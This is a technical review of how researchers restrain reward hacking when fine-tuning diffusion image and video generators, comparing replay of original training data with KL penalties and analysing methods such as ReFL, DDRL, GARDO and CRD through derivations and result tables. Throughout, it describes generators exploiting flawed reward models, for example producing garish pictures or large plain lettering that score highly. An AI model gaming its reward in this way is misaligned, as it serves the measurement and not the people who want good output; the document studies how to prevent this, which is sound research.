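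Even with replay, the model lost variety that the reward did not cover. The researchers sorted generated people into four skin-tone groups and measured how far the shares were from equal, on a scale where 0 means equal shares and about 0.87 means that everyone falls into one group. Training on ImageReward raised the figure from 0.567 to 0.659. Training on skin-tone balance alone lowered it to 0.479, but the ImageReward score fell from 0.273 to 0.093. Training on ImageReward, skin-tone balance and an object-detection score together gave 0.499 for balance and 0.701 for ImageReward. Adding measurable qualities to the reward worked much better than relying on replay to preserve them.

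### When a comparison leaves replay out

Later papers often use ReFL as a baseline, but their results are evidence about replay only if their version of ReFL kept the original loss. *Prompt Optimizer of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Abstract Concept Understanding* (2024) kept this loss to limit over-optimisation when applying ReFL to SDXL, a larger successor to the early Stable Diffusion models.

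*Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) introduced AlignProp, which backpropagates the reward gradient through a random number of denoising steps. People preferred its image quality to ReFL's in 71.2% of comparisons. The paper gives the ReFL baseline's number of denoising steps and its single step of backpropagation, but does not mention the diffusion loss. If the baseline omitted that loss, AlignProp beat a version of ReFL that lacked ReFL's main restraint on reward hacking.

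The same doubt applies to *ImageReFL* (2025), which reports that ReFL makes a model's images much less varied. To counter this, it uses the base model for the early denoising steps and the fine-tuned weights only for the later ones. In a study with 20 participants and 4,800 votes, this method beat ReFL on variety and on matching the prompt. This is a good reason to doubt that ReFL preserves variety, but it would be evidence against replay only if the ReFL in the comparison used replay.

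### Pairs chosen for their looks

The phrase "original data" is slightly misleading in these studies. Lee and colleagues took their LAION pairs from a subset with predicted aesthetic scores of 6.5 or more. Xu and colleagues also used a subset of 625,000 pairs selected by aesthetic score, and Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at 6. The base models were also trained on much plainer images. Replay on the filtered pairs therefore continues to train the model to predict noise on captioned images, but also pulls it towards images that the LAION aesthetic predictor scores highly.

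The scores in Zhang and colleagues' table fit this account. All four methods with replay ended with a higher aesthetic score than the base model, even RAFT, whose training had failed. DRaFT, the only method without replay, ended with a lower one. On a second set of prompts, DRaFT scored 5.279, almost the same as the base model's 5.269, while the others scored between 5.363 and 5.477. Because only one method lacked replay, the pattern could be a coincidence. Still, the aesthetic score is not an independent check on a run that replays images chosen by the same predictor.

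Filtering the pairs can help if the aim is attractive pictures, because training on them then changes the model in roughly the same way as the reward does. It also biases the model toward the narrow range of images the predictor scores highly. To separate these effects, one could train the base model on the filtered pairs without a reward, and compare replay on filtered pairs with replay on a random sample. Lee and colleagues' ablation includes neither test, so some of the apparent restraint in these studies may be ordinary fine-tuning on better pictures.

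*Bridging the Gap* (Niu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) took selection much further, using just 1,700 pairs for the diffusion loss. To make them, a generator that takes extra guidance produced several images for each prompt, ImageReward removed the weaker ones, and people picked the best of the rest. The reward used an object detector to check whether an image contained the right objects in the right numbers. Training on the sum of the two losses raised the detector-based score of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 0.337 to 0.383, while FID changed little, from 18.75 to 18.38.

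These pairs are already examples of images that the reward scores highly, so the diffusion loss also trains the model on the task, and some of the improvement may come from the pairs alone. The stable FID is reassuring, but the target score also changed little. The model could memorise a set of only 1,700 images, and in a longer run the set would probably do little to prevent reward hacking on kinds of scene it doesn't contain.

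### Replay for a two-step generator

Some newer generators make an image in one or two steps. Developers produce them by distillation, in which a fast model learns to imitate a slow one. The ordinary diffusion loss is unsuitable for replay in these models because it trains the network to remove noise over many small steps. This damages the ability to generate in one or two steps that the model learned from distillation, and makes the images blurry.

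Jia, Nan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward*, therefore replayed the distillation loss. Their main model was a latent consistency model, which learns to jump from any point on the slow model's denoising path straight to the finished image. Its loss penalises differences between the jumps from two neighbouring points:

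L = E[d(f_θ(xₜ, t, c), f_θ(x̂ₜ₋₁, t − 1, c))]

Here f_θ is the fast model, x̂ₜ₋₁ is the result of one step by the slow model from xₜ, and d measures the difference between the two outputs. The replay data were the 700,000 pairs from the distillation stage. SDXL had generated the images, but the pairs were still original data for the fast model.

The method, LaSRO, trains a second network to imitate the reward model on the generator's compressed images, which provides a gradient even when the original reward has none. LaSRO then alternates between updating the generator and updating the second network, so that this network stays accurate as the images change. In the generator's loss, the distillation term has a weight of 500, and the reward terms for the one-step and two-step images have weights of 0.5 and 1.

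Jia and colleagues used ImageReward as the target, saved checkpoints every 1,000 updates up to 5,000, and plotted FID against the target score. LaSRO had lower FID at a given reward than the other reinforcement-learning methods. At each method's checkpoint with the lowest FID, LaSRO had raised the two-step model's ImageReward score from 0.781 to 0.998, while the other methods had reached between 0.821 and 0.836.

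Every method on the plot used the same distillation loss and the same pairs, so these curves do not measure the benefit of replay. They do show that a trade-off remains with replay, and that how good it is depends on the method used to raise the reward. FID also means something different here than in Lee and colleagues' study, because the reference images came from a collection that people had curated for quality. A lower FID therefore partly reflects more attractive pictures.

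Jia and colleagues could not use replay on SDXL-Turbo, another fast generator, because its distillation loss depends on a second network that judges the images, which its developers had not released. They instead cut the learning rate from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁸. The two-step ImageReward score still rose from 0.839 to 0.957, but they report only this target score for the run, so we can't tell whether the slower training protected the images as well as replay would have. Anyone fine-tuning someone else's distilled model may face the same obstacle, because replay needs the original loss as well as suitable pairs.

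## What a penalty on data restrains and what it leaves free

Replay can slow a model's drift away from its original images, as in the ablation by Lee and colleagues, but such experiments stop long before training has settled. The KL penalty and replay each have a formula that describes where training ends up, and the results differ. Replay strongly penalizes a model for no longer producing images like those in the data, but penalizes it fairly lightly for starting to produce images that the data does not contain.

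### The diffusion loss as forward KL

From here on, q(x | c) is the distribution of the replayed images x for a prompt c, and p is the fine-tuned model's distribution. The forward KL divergence averages over the data:

KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[log q(x | c)] − E_q[log p(x | c)]

Training cannot change the first term, so lowering this divergence means raising the probability that the model gives to the replayed images. No one can compute that probability directly for a diffusion model, but the path from a clean image to pure noise can be split into steps. Ye and colleagues give the argument in an appendix:

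1. Take a replayed image and add noise little by little until only noise remains. The data and the noising rule together define a distribution over such paths. The generator, which runs from noise to image, defines another.
2. The divergence between the two path distributions is a sum over timesteps, plus terms that training cannot change. Each timestep compares two Gaussian distributions for the slightly cleaner image xₜ₋₁. One uses both xₜ and the original image, while the generator's uses xₜ and the prompt.
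3. The two Gaussians have the same variance, so the divergence between them is the squared distance between their means, divided by twice that variance.
4. Each mean combines xₜ with a noise term in the same fixed way. The noise term is the true noise ε in one mean and the predicted noise ε_θ in the other. Subtracting the means cancels xₜ and leaves the prediction error.

The total is

E Σₜ wₜ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t, c)‖² + constant,

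where wₜ depends only on the timestep. This is the diffusion loss with a weight for each noise level. Ordinary training sets all the weights to one, which changes how much an error at each level counts. A network that could predict as well as possible at every level would have the same optimum either way. The divergence between paths is also never smaller than the divergence between the finished images, so pushing down the first limits the second.

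### The same error on different images

The usual KL penalty is the reverse divergence, KL(p ‖ p_base). The same splitting works here, and each step contributes a multiple of the squared difference between the two networks' predictions on the fine-tuned model's own half-finished picture xₜ:

‖ε_θ(xₜ, t, c) − ε_base(xₜ, t, c)‖².

The replay and KL penalties are similar. Replay compares the model's prediction with the true noise, which no network can predict exactly. The best possible prediction is the average of all the noise that could have produced the mixture, and the expected diffusion loss equals an unavoidable error plus the squared distance from that prediction. If the base model predicts as well as possible on the data, replay penalises the same quantity as the KL penalty, the squared difference between the fine-tuned and base predictions, but measures it on noised data.

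The images on which a penalty is computed affect what it can detect. Reverse KL gives a small penalty when a model stops making some images, because the probability they lose has to go to others. *ARMOR* (2026), a paper on language models, gives the common but slightly too strong view that reverse KL penalises a model for unlikely samples "but not for missing valid regions of the reference support". If a model stops making nine-tenths of the base model's output and makes the rest in the old proportions, its reverse KL is only log 10, or about 2.3. Its forward KL is infinite, because some images in the data have become impossible.

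Forward KL penalizes a model much less for making images rare than for eliminating them. If a style makes up 1% of the data and the fine-tuned model makes it a thousand times rarer, the forward KL rises by only about 0.06. A model can therefore nearly lose a minor style with little effect on the average diffusion loss.

### Where each penalty leads

To compare the end points, assume for now that the base model has learned the data perfectly, so that q describes both. Let a = r/β be the score measured in units of β. After dividing by β and dropping constants, the two objectives for a prompt are:

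- Reverse KL: Σ p·a − Σ p·log(p/q)
- Forward KL: Σ p·a + Σ q·log p

For reverse KL, the optimum is the familiar reweighting by the exponential of the score:

p = q·exp(a)/Z.

For forward KL, moving a little probability from one possible image to another must gain nothing at the optimum. The derivative of the objective with respect to p(x), which is a + q/p, must therefore be the same for every such image. Setting it equal to a constant μ gives

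p = q/(μ − a).

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) derive both formulas in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They show that exactly one μ makes the second set of probabilities add up to one if the data includes an image with the highest score. This μ is larger than any of the scores.

The second formula becomes easier to read after one more step. Multiply both sides by μ − a and add up over all images, which gives μ = 1 + ā, where ā is the average scaled score under p. So

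p = q/(1 + ā − a).

Under forward KL, an image with an average score keeps its original probability, and an image ten units below the average keeps one-eleventh of it. Reverse KL reduces the probability of low-scoring images much more, since a gap of ten units changes the odds between two images by a factor of about 22,000. Near the top, forward KL allows larger increases than reverse KL, and the probability rises steeply as an image's lead over the average approaches one unit.

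### Three images, one of them a hack

Suppose that for some prompt the data contains a plain photo with probability 0.70, an attractive photo with probability 0.29, and a garish picture with probability 0.01. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. People like the attractive photo best, so the garish picture's score is an error that training can exploit. The table shows the optimum for several values of β.

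| Penalty | β | Plain | Attractive | Garish | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 2 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.44 |
| Forward KL | 2 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Reverse KL | 1 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Forward KL | 1 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 1.03 |
| Reverse KL | 0.455 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 1.03 |
| Reverse KL | 0.125 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.99 |
| Forward KL | 0.125 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.92 | 1.88 |

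At β = 1, forward KL gives the garish picture a probability of 0.37, against 0.05 for reverse KL, but it also allows a much higher average score. For a fair comparison, loosening reverse KL to β = 0.455 brings it to the same average of 1.03. Forward KL then produces the plain photo twice as often as reverse KL, the garish picture nearly twice as often, and the attractive photo less than half as often. Forward KL reaches this score by mixing plain photos with hacks, while reverse KL reaches it mostly with attractive photos.

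Of these two models, the diffusion loss would wrongly favor the one with more garish pictures, whose forward KL from the data is 0.47, compared with 0.74 for the other. This is expected because the forward penalty's optimum always has the lowest forward KL of all models with the same average score. A good diffusion loss therefore shows that the model still covers the data, though it may also make many hacked pictures.

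The strength of the penalty matters at least as much as its direction. The forward and reverse KL optima are almost the same at β = 2, and both consist mostly of the garish picture at β = 0.125. Forward KL still keeps more of the ordinary images at β = 0.125, where the plain photo has a probability of 0.04, compared with less than one in 100,000 under reverse KL. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove that probability concentrates in a similar way in language models trained on reasoning problems. Under a fixed KL penalty, one way of solving a problem takes nearly all the probability once its lead in reward is large enough relative to β.

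GX-Chen and colleagues argue that variety in reward training depends mainly on β and on the relative sizes of the rewards and the original probabilities. The usual labels, "mode-seeking" (settling on one kind of output) for reverse KL and "mass-covering" for forward KL, therefore fit reward training poorly. They also point out that neither penalty changes the ratio between two outputs with equal scores. This means that neither can add variety that the data lacks. If the data has fifteen photos for every watercolour and both score the same, the optimal model will produce them in the same ratio.

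### An image that the data does not contain

Removing the garish picture from the data makes q = (0.70, 0.30, 0). With β = 1 and the same scores, reverse KL gives (0.46, 0.54, 0), because the penalty is infinite if the model produces an image that the base model cannot make. Forward KL gives (0.35, 0.30, 0.35), so more than a third of the output is the garish picture, which never appears in the data.

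Moving a small share δ of the probability from the two photos to the garish picture multiplies each photo's probability by 1 − δ. This raises the forward KL by about δ, which lowers the objective by about βδ. The move also raises the average score by δ times the garish picture's lead over the current average, so the objective improves whenever that lead is greater than β. The penalty depends only on the probabilities of the two photos, so it is the same whether the new picture is a tasteful photo in a new style or a smear of neon.

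A stronger penalty can close this gap. In the example, the garish picture disappears from the forward-KL optimum once β exceeds about 1.54. But that threshold depends on how far the reward model can overrate a strange picture, which nobody knows before training.

A real diffusion model rarely gives any picture a probability of exactly zero, but the result is similar when the probability is very small. If the garish picture has a probability of one in ten thousand in the data, training with a forward KL penalty still gives it a probability of about 0.35, while reverse KL gives it about 0.0005. The loss Lee and colleagues used avoids the problem because its reward only weights images the base model has already made.

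### When the base model is a poor judge

Ye and colleagues blame reverse KL for much of the reward hacking in diffusion models, although it looks safer in the three-image example. They dispute the assumption that the base model can accurately estimate how unlikely a garish picture is. The penalty compares the two networks on pictures that the fine-tuned model generates. As reward training makes those pictures less like the ones the base model was trained on, the base model's predictions may be poor. Small differences at each step can also add up to a large change over the whole path. In one of their video runs, the measured KL divergence levelled off while noisy textures still appeared.

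In the example, suppose that the base network assigns the garish picture a probability of 0.05 when the true figure is 0.01. The formula for the reverse-KL optimum is still correct, but because it starts from the wrong probabilities, the optimum with β = 1 makes the picture about 21% of the time instead of 5%.

Replay avoids this source of error because it compares each prediction with noise that the training program added to a known image. However, it measures nothing on unfamiliar pictures, where reverse KL's measurement is unreliable. There, replay relies on side effects inside the network and on the fact that any probability given to new pictures must be taken from old ones.

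Results differ on how badly reverse KL does in practice. *GARDO* (2025) reports that a KL penalty on only about 10% of the generated images was enough to prevent reward hacking, as long as those images had the most uncertain rewards. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a penalty on the model's own samples is inherently unreliable, though it may have worked because of how the samples were chosen.

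Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), however, find in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* that a KL penalty mainly slows training, and that runs with and without it show similar hacking once they reach similar rewards. The reverse-KL formula may explain why. Suppose training has no penalty, but each update is the best small step from the current model, with the step's size measured by KL. After n steps of size η, the model's distribution is proportional to q·exp(nηr), which is exactly the reverse-KL optimum for β = 1/(nη). In this ideal case, the penalty only determines where along the path training stops. Real runs do not follow the path exactly. In Liu and colleagues' Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium runs, for instance, the penalty preserved more variety at about the same reward.

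### A reward transform that the code leaves out

Ye and colleagues recognise that simply replacing reverse KL with forward KL leads to what they call an "incorrect optimum". Their theorem corrects this by changing the reward. In place of a, the objective uses

−exp(−(a − z)), with z = log Σ q·exp(a).

Putting this into the forward-KL formula gives p = q/(μ + exp(−(a − z))). With μ = 0, this becomes q·exp(a − z), which sums to one by the definition of z. The optimum is therefore the same as under reverse KL, but with the data in place of the base model. Training no longer depends on the probabilities the base model assigns to strange pictures, and the optimum no longer includes pictures missing from the data.

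The transform shrinks differences between high scores. In the three-image example, with β = 1, the scores of 0, 1 and 2 become −1.56, −0.57 and −0.21. The attractive photo's lead over the plain one barely changes, but the garish picture's lead over the attractive photo falls from 1 to 0.36. The transformed score never rises above zero, however high the original score.

*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), a paper on language models, derives the same kind of transform and also shows the reverse case, in which forward KL with plain rewards has the same optimum as reverse KL with the high rewards stretched. In the example, the two reward gaps of 1 become 0.68 and 3.64, which is why the garish picture does so well.

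The algorithm that Ye and colleagues use in practice leaves out the transform. They say this keeps the rewards on a scale comparable with rival methods. The algorithm also drops the weights wₜ, uses the average reward of a group of samples for z, and divides by the group's standard deviation.

Leaving out the transform restores the plain forward-KL optimum, which gives the garish picture in the example a probability of 0.37 instead of 0.05. Dividing by the standard deviation may make this worse. As the images in a group become more alike, their scores usually do too, so a small difference in score counts for more. In effect, β falls as variety disappears. The division also makes the objective change during training, so no single formula gives the optimum.

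The theorem is correct for the objective it describes, but it does not cover the code as run. The algorithm may still work well, but only experiments can show whether it does, and the theorem would not explain its success.

### One network for every prompt

All these formulas treat each prompt separately and let training adjust the probability of each image independently. If that were realistic, replay would restrain the model only on prompts in the replay data, and a photo captioned "harbour at dusk" would have no effect on pictures of dragons. Ye and colleagues draw each prompt together with a matching data sample, as their theorem requires. In ReFL, however, the replay pairs came from LAION and the reward prompts came from users, so these formulas imply that replay should have had almost no effect on most of the reward prompts.

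A real generator uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update on one image changes the probabilities of others. Huang and colleagues give a first-order formula for this. Let Uᵢ be the gradient of the log-probability of sample i with respect to the weights. An update on sample j, with step size η and reward signal Aⱼ, changes the log-probability of sample i by about

η·Aⱼ·(Uᵢ · Uⱼ).

Making j more likely also makes i more likely if the two gradients point in similar directions, and less likely if they point in opposite directions. Huang and colleagues found that when a language model solved math problems, solutions using the same method were much more strongly linked than those using different methods.

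The formula also holds for replay, with Aⱼ = 1 for every replayed image. If a hack adds the same grain or garish colour to every picture, an update on almost any clean photo probably counteracts it, even when the captions have nothing in common. Replay probably does less against a hack that looks ordinary in each image, such as the same pleasant face in every portrait, because the replay data contains many such faces. This is a prediction from the formula, and it would depend on the network and the data.

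Shared weights can also remove the difference between forward and reverse KL. For example, a generator might only be able to shift the average colour saturation of its images, with saturation normally distributed and its standard deviation fixed. If the average shifts by s standard deviations, both divergences equal s²/2, so the two penalties lead to the same model for the same β and reward.

The two penalties differ again if the generator can also change the spread. For a shift of ten spreads, the reverse KL penalty is still at least 50, but the forward KL penalty can be as low as 2.3, because the model can widen its range of saturation until it covers both the original images and much more vivid ones. The practical effect of replay therefore depends on which changes the network can make easily, and the direction of the divergence does not determine that.

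*EMA Policy Gradient* compared the two directions directly in a real network, a language model trained to answer questions with a search tool. The model scored 42.3% with forward KL and 36.4% with reverse KL, and forward KL kept its output more varied for most of the run. Reverse KL caught up only after a further change to how the training computed it. But both penalties compared the trained model's word probabilities with the reference model's on text that the trained model was writing. Forward KL in that form still depends on the reference model's probabilities for unfamiliar text, so its success is not evidence for replay on original data.

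## Data penalties in online reinforcement learning

In December 2025, Ye and colleagues published a far larger test of replay than the early studies, using about a million GPU hours. Their method, DDRL (data-regularized diffusion reinforcement learning), adds the diffusion loss to GRPO. The algorithm differs from the one its theorem describes, so the evidence for it comes from these experiments.

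Ye and colleagues compared DDRL with two other forms of GRPO. Flow-GRPO has a KL penalty. DanceGRPO has no penalty, but starts all the images for a prompt from the same noise, which they regard as a weak substitute for one.

### The algorithm and its cost

One iteration of DDRL has five steps:

1. Take a prompt and one matching image or video from the replay data.
2. Generate a group of images for the prompt with the current model, keep the half-finished states, and score the results.
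3. Subtract the group's average score from each score, then divide by the group's standard deviation and by β. The result is the image's advantage, A.
4. At each chosen timestep, add noise to the replayed image and measure how well the network predicts it. Subtract A times the log-probability of the move that the generator made at that timestep.
5. Add up these losses and update the weights once.

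The loss for one generated image at one timestep is therefore

L = ‖ε − ε_θ(x̃ₜ, t, c)‖² − A · log p_θ(xₜ | xₜ₊₁, c),

where x̃ₜ is the noised replay image, and xₜ₊₁ and xₜ are neighbouring states on the way to the generated one. The second term is the usual policy-gradient term, and only the first restrains the model.

A KL penalty needs the base model's predictions during training, so a second network usually has to stay in memory. DDRL needs only replay images, collected or generated beforehand. This saves a lot of memory when training changes all the weights, but little with a low-rank adapter, because switching the adapter off turns the network back into the base model.

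Replay adds computation. With groups of eight videos and ten trained timesteps, the reward term needs 80 network evaluations per prompt. DDRL's full schedule adds a diffusion loss to each of them, for a total of 160. A reduced schedule computes the diffusion loss only once per generated video, at a random timestep, for a total of 88.

Ye and colleagues' results for the reduced schedule are mixed, although they call it equally effective. After 256 iterations on a video reward, it scored 0.636 with text prompts, against 0.627 for the full schedule. When the model also received an opening image, it scored 0.143, against 0.180 for the full schedule. The base model scored 0.079 on that task, so the reduced schedule produced less than two-thirds of the full schedule's gain.

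### Lettering in Stable Diffusion 3.5

The text-to-image test trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to write legible words. A text-recognition program (OCR) reads each picture, and the more letters that would have to change to match the requested text, the lower the reward. A model can exploit this reward by putting large, plain lettering in the middle of the picture and neglecting the scene around it.

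Ye and colleagues trained a rank-32 adapter for about 300 iterations, with 24 images per prompt and a weight of 0.001 on the diffusion loss. The base model had generated all the replay images, so the experiment tested synthetic replay and provides no direct evidence about original training pairs. Many of the replay images had misspelt text, but they had the detailed backgrounds that the reward does not measure.

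The vote margin in the table is the share of comparisons with DDRL that a method won, minus the share it lost. CLIPScore measures how well an image matches its prompt.

| Model | Text accuracy (target) | CLIPScore | PickScore | ImageReward | Vote margin against DDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.566 | 0.321 | 0.865 | 1.13 | – |
| DanceGRPO | 0.846 | 0.309 | 0.837 | 0.80 | −53.0 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.845 | 0.313 | 0.855 | 1.03 | −22.1 |
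| DDRL | 0.823 | 0.320 | 0.865 | 1.14 | 0 |

DDRL kept all three held-out scores at the base model's level. Ye and colleagues chose checkpoints with similar text accuracy, the target score, but DDRL's was slightly lower than its rivals'. This gap probably doesn't explain the difference in held-out scores. DDRL's gain in text accuracy was 92% of Flow-GRPO's, so if Flow-GRPO's ImageReward score fell steadily as its accuracy rose, it would have lost about 0.09 of the total 0.10 points by the time it reached DDRL's accuracy.

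The methods compared with DDRL almost certainly trained adapters too, because the setup copies Flow-GRPO's, including the adapter, and the DanceGRPO run is Flow-GRPO without the KL penalty and with shared starting noise. If so, a rank-32 adapter alone did not stop DanceGRPO from losing 0.33 points of ImageReward and most of its votes against DDRL.

DanceGRPO is also the closest available comparison to DDRL without replay, but the runs differ in their starting noise and may also differ in their use of classifier-free guidance. With guidance, the network predicts the noise both with and without the prompt, and the sampler exaggerates the difference, which usually gives clearer images that fit the prompt better. Flow-GRPO uses guidance in training, while Ye and colleagues generally train DDRL without it. But they made the replay images with guidance, so replay also taught the network to imitate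 its own guided output, which may account for some of DDRL's quality.

People preferred DDRL's pictures to those from two models that had partly hacked the reward. No reported vote compares DDRL with the base model, so it is unknown whether people also prefer DDRL's pictures to the base model's. The held-out scores suggest that DDRL lost little in exchange for better lettering.

The run also ended at a text accuracy of 0.82, well short of the highest possible reward. Later experiments on the same base model and reward reach 0.92 to 0.97. The replay that was sufficient at 0.82 may not be sufficient at those levels, just as replay became insufficient when ReFL ran longer.

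### Videos and real data

The video experiments are closer to replay on original data. They started from the 2-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Cosmos2.5, NVIDIA's model for generating physically realistic video. The replay data were real videos from the curated collection that NVIDIA had used to fine-tune the model before reinforcement learning. Training updated all the weights, without an adapter.

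The experiments used two rewards. VideoAlign, in this setup, averages three scores from a vision-language model, for visual quality, motion quality and fidelity to the prompt. VBench averages five automatic measures of qualities such as smooth motion and a consistent background. The models learned to make videos both from text alone and from text with an opening image.

In runs of 256 iterations with the 2B model, people preferred the base model's videos to those from DanceGRPO and from Flow-GRPO at two penalty strengths. Against each, the base model won between 32% and 84% of comparisons and lost at most 8%. DDRL beat the base model in 32% of comparisons, lost in 16% and tied in the rest. The percentages are all even, which would fit 50 comparisons per method. If so, DDRL won 16 comparisons and lost 8, a difference that could be chance, but some of the other methods' losses to the base model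 were far too large to be chance.

A stronger KL penalty did not solve the problem. The run that produced noisy textures despite a level KL curve used a β of 0.1, ten times the value in the main comparison. A level curve therefore does not guarantee image quality. But the run does not prove that the base model's predictions were wrong, because the curve may level off at a large divergence, and visible noise may add little to the KL.

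For the main comparison, Ye and colleagues used over 15% of their computing to tune the competing methods. They halved the training to 128 iterations, evaluated videos generated with a running average of the weights, and tried β values from 0.001 to 0.1 for Flow-GRPO. For the 14B model, they also lowered the learning rate. They set β to 0.01 for DDRL, the value that worked best for Flow-GRPO. The table shows the VideoAlign scores, with the vote margins against DDRL in brackets.

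| Model and task | Base model | DanceGRPO | Flow-GRPO | DDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, text only | 0.408 (−22.9) | 0.715 (−10.5) | 0.408 (−6.7) | 0.604 |
| 2B, opening image | 0.079 (−4.2) | 0.254 (−6.4) | 0.069 (−13.0) | 0.177 |
| 14B, text only | 0.359 (−8.4) | 0.494 (−4.9) | 0.476 (−6.7) | 0.555 |
| 14B, opening image | 0.058 (−12.5) | 0.160 (−5.9) | 0.128 (−11.6) | 0.134 |

DDRL also won all twelve votes on the VBench models, by 3.1 to 15.7 points. On the 2B model with text prompts, it raised all three parts of the VideoAlign score, including fidelity to the prompt, which DanceGRPO lowered.

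Most of the individual margins are weak evidence. The roughly 9,600 votes cover 24 pairings, or about 400 each, so chance alone can shift a margin by 7 to 10 points, depending on the number of ties. Only six of the 24 margins are above 10. All 24 favour DDRL, which is much stronger evidence, even though they all come from the same few DDRL models and the same fifteen voters, half of them authors.

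Flow-GRPO training barely changed the 2B model's VideoAlign scores, so its videos should have done about as well as the base model's in votes against DDRL. But its margin was 16 points better than the base model's with text prompts and 9 points worse with opening images. Either the votes are noisier than sampling error alone would explain, or Flow-GRPO changed the videos in ways that the scores missed.

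The same table weakens the claim that only DDRL raised the reward in a way people liked. In seven of the eight settings, including VBench, DanceGRPO lost to DDRL by a smaller margin than the base model did. This suggests that people would often have preferred DanceGRPO's videos to the base model's, though such indirect comparisons can mislead. After 256 iterations, people had clearly preferred the base model. Shorter training and averaged weights may therefore have prevented much of the hacking without any penalty, and replay added a smaller benefit.

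Ye and colleagues also applied DDRL directly to a pretrained model, without first doing supervised fine-tuning on the curated videos. Rewards were similar to those from the usual sequence of 20,000 fine-tuning iterations followed by DDRL, and the diffusion loss was 0.119, compared with 0.121 for the usual sequence. NVIDIA's project page presents skipping fine-tuning as a way to simplify training, although generating videos for the reward used the most compute either way.

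The result only partly helps in judging replay, because it suggests that the diffusion loss in DDRL acts partly as fine-tuning on good videos, as well as restraining the model. The effect is probably smaller in the main tests, where the model had already seen the curated collection, but no run continued the fine-tuning without a reward, so its size is unknown. Memorisation is unlikely to matter, since 128 iterations with 16 prompts each use only about 2,000 videos, once each.

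### Repairing the KL penalty

Other researchers have kept the KL penalty and tried to fix its faults. *GARDO* argues that penalising every image also discourages images whose high scores are justified, so it penalises only those whose scores look suspicious.

The method applies the KL penalty to roughly the 10% of images with the highest uncertainty. An image's uncertainty is the share of the batch it beats on the target reward, minus the average share it beats on the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. For example, an image that beats 95% of the batch on text accuracy, the target reward, but only 20% and 30% on the other two has an uncertainty of 0.70.

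GARDO also makes the current model the new reference when it has moved too far from the old one, or after a fixed number of updates. If an image has an above-average reward, GARDO multiplies its advantage by the distance to the most similar image in its group, so high-reward images that look different from the others count for more.

Resetting the reference lets the model keep improving, but it weakens the KL penalty's usual guarantee because the model can also keep drifting. If the penalty covered every image and training reached the optimum before each reset, k rounds would produce the same model as training with a fixed reference and a penalty of β/k.

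*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CRD, a method that uses both a fixed reference and a moving one. Like PRDP, CRD trains the model by regression on the formula for the optimum under a KL penalty. It removes the unknown constant in that formula by subtracting a group average, whereas PRDP compares images in pairs. CRD estimates how much more likely an image has become from the difference in diffusion loss between the current model and a slowly updated copy.

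Because that copy follows the current model, it can't prevent a slow drift. CRD therefore adds a KL penalty towards the original model. The penalty compares the current model with the original model's guided predictions, because the unguided ones are much weaker and would lower image quality. Its strength is proportional to the image's reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. This lets low-reward images change quickly but applies nearly the full penalty to images near the top of the scale, where hacking is most likely. The current model, the copy and the model that generates the images are three adapters on one set of frozen weights, so the extra models use little memory.

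Both studies used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the text-accuracy reward and rank-32 adapters, like Ye and colleagues. PickScore is on a different scale here.

| Study and method | Text accuracy (target) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GARDO*: base model | 0.58 | 22.40 | 0.83 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.93 | 21.82 | 0.61 |
| GRPO with a plain KL penalty | 0.86 | 22.45 | 0.90 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 22.41 | 0.92 |
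| Zhu and colleagues: base model | 0.59 | 22.34 | 0.87 |
| Flow-GRPO, no penalty | 0.93 | 21.79 | 0.58 |
| Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty | 0.92 | 22.44 | 0.95 |
| CRD | 0.92 | 22.40 | 0.87 |

GARDO and CRD both reach a text accuracy of 0.92 without falling below the base model on these scores. GARDO uses ImageReward to choose which images to penalise, so that score is not properly held out. PickScore and HPSv3, a newer preference model, are held out, and GARDO scored 9.75 on HPSv3 against the base model's 9.70. After 1,400 updates instead of 600, GARDO's text accuracy rose to 0.96 but its HPSv3 score fell to 9.51, so quality declined somewhat with longer training.

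*GARDO* also overstates how sufficient it is to penalise a tenth of the images. Without the bonus for different-looking images, the method's HPSv3 score fell to 9.22 with the text reward and 8.61 with the GenEval reward. Even the complete method reached only 9.27 with GenEval, though that is still much better than the 6.73 of the run without a penalty. The complete method also made more varied images than the base model.

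The results for plain KL penalties weaken the case for DDRL most. In both studies, these penalties kept PickScore and ImageReward slightly above the base model's level, with higher text accuracy than DDRL reached. In Ye and colleagues' test, by contrast, Flow-GRPO fell below the base model on every held-out score. A team's own baseline can be weaker than necessary even after honest tuning, and results depend heavily on the strength of the penalty.

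A difference in how advantages are normalized may also explain part of the conflict. DDRL divides them by the group's standard deviation, but *GARDO*'s run with a plain KL penalty did not. Dropping this division from the run without a penalty raised its ImageReward score from 0.61 to 0.68 and lowered text accuracy by only 0.01.

The test prompts probably differed as well. Zhu and colleagues computed the held-out scores on DrawBench, a general set of prompts, where the base model's ImageReward score was 0.87. It was 0.83 in *GARDO* and 1.13 in Ye and colleagues' test. A model that has learned to fill a picture with lettering may do so only when a prompt asks for words, so testing on general prompts might not reveal the damage.

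A plain KL penalty clearly slows learning. In *GARDO*, the run with the penalty scored 0.81 on GenEval after 2,000 updates, against 0.95 without it. In a separate counting task, a penalty of 0.04 held accuracy to 0.41, compared with 0.77 for both the unpenalised run and the GARDO method. The models trained on one to nine objects were then tested on drawing ten. GARDO was right 38% of the time, the unpenalised run 28% and the base model 1%, so a good restraint need not prevent a model from learning something new.

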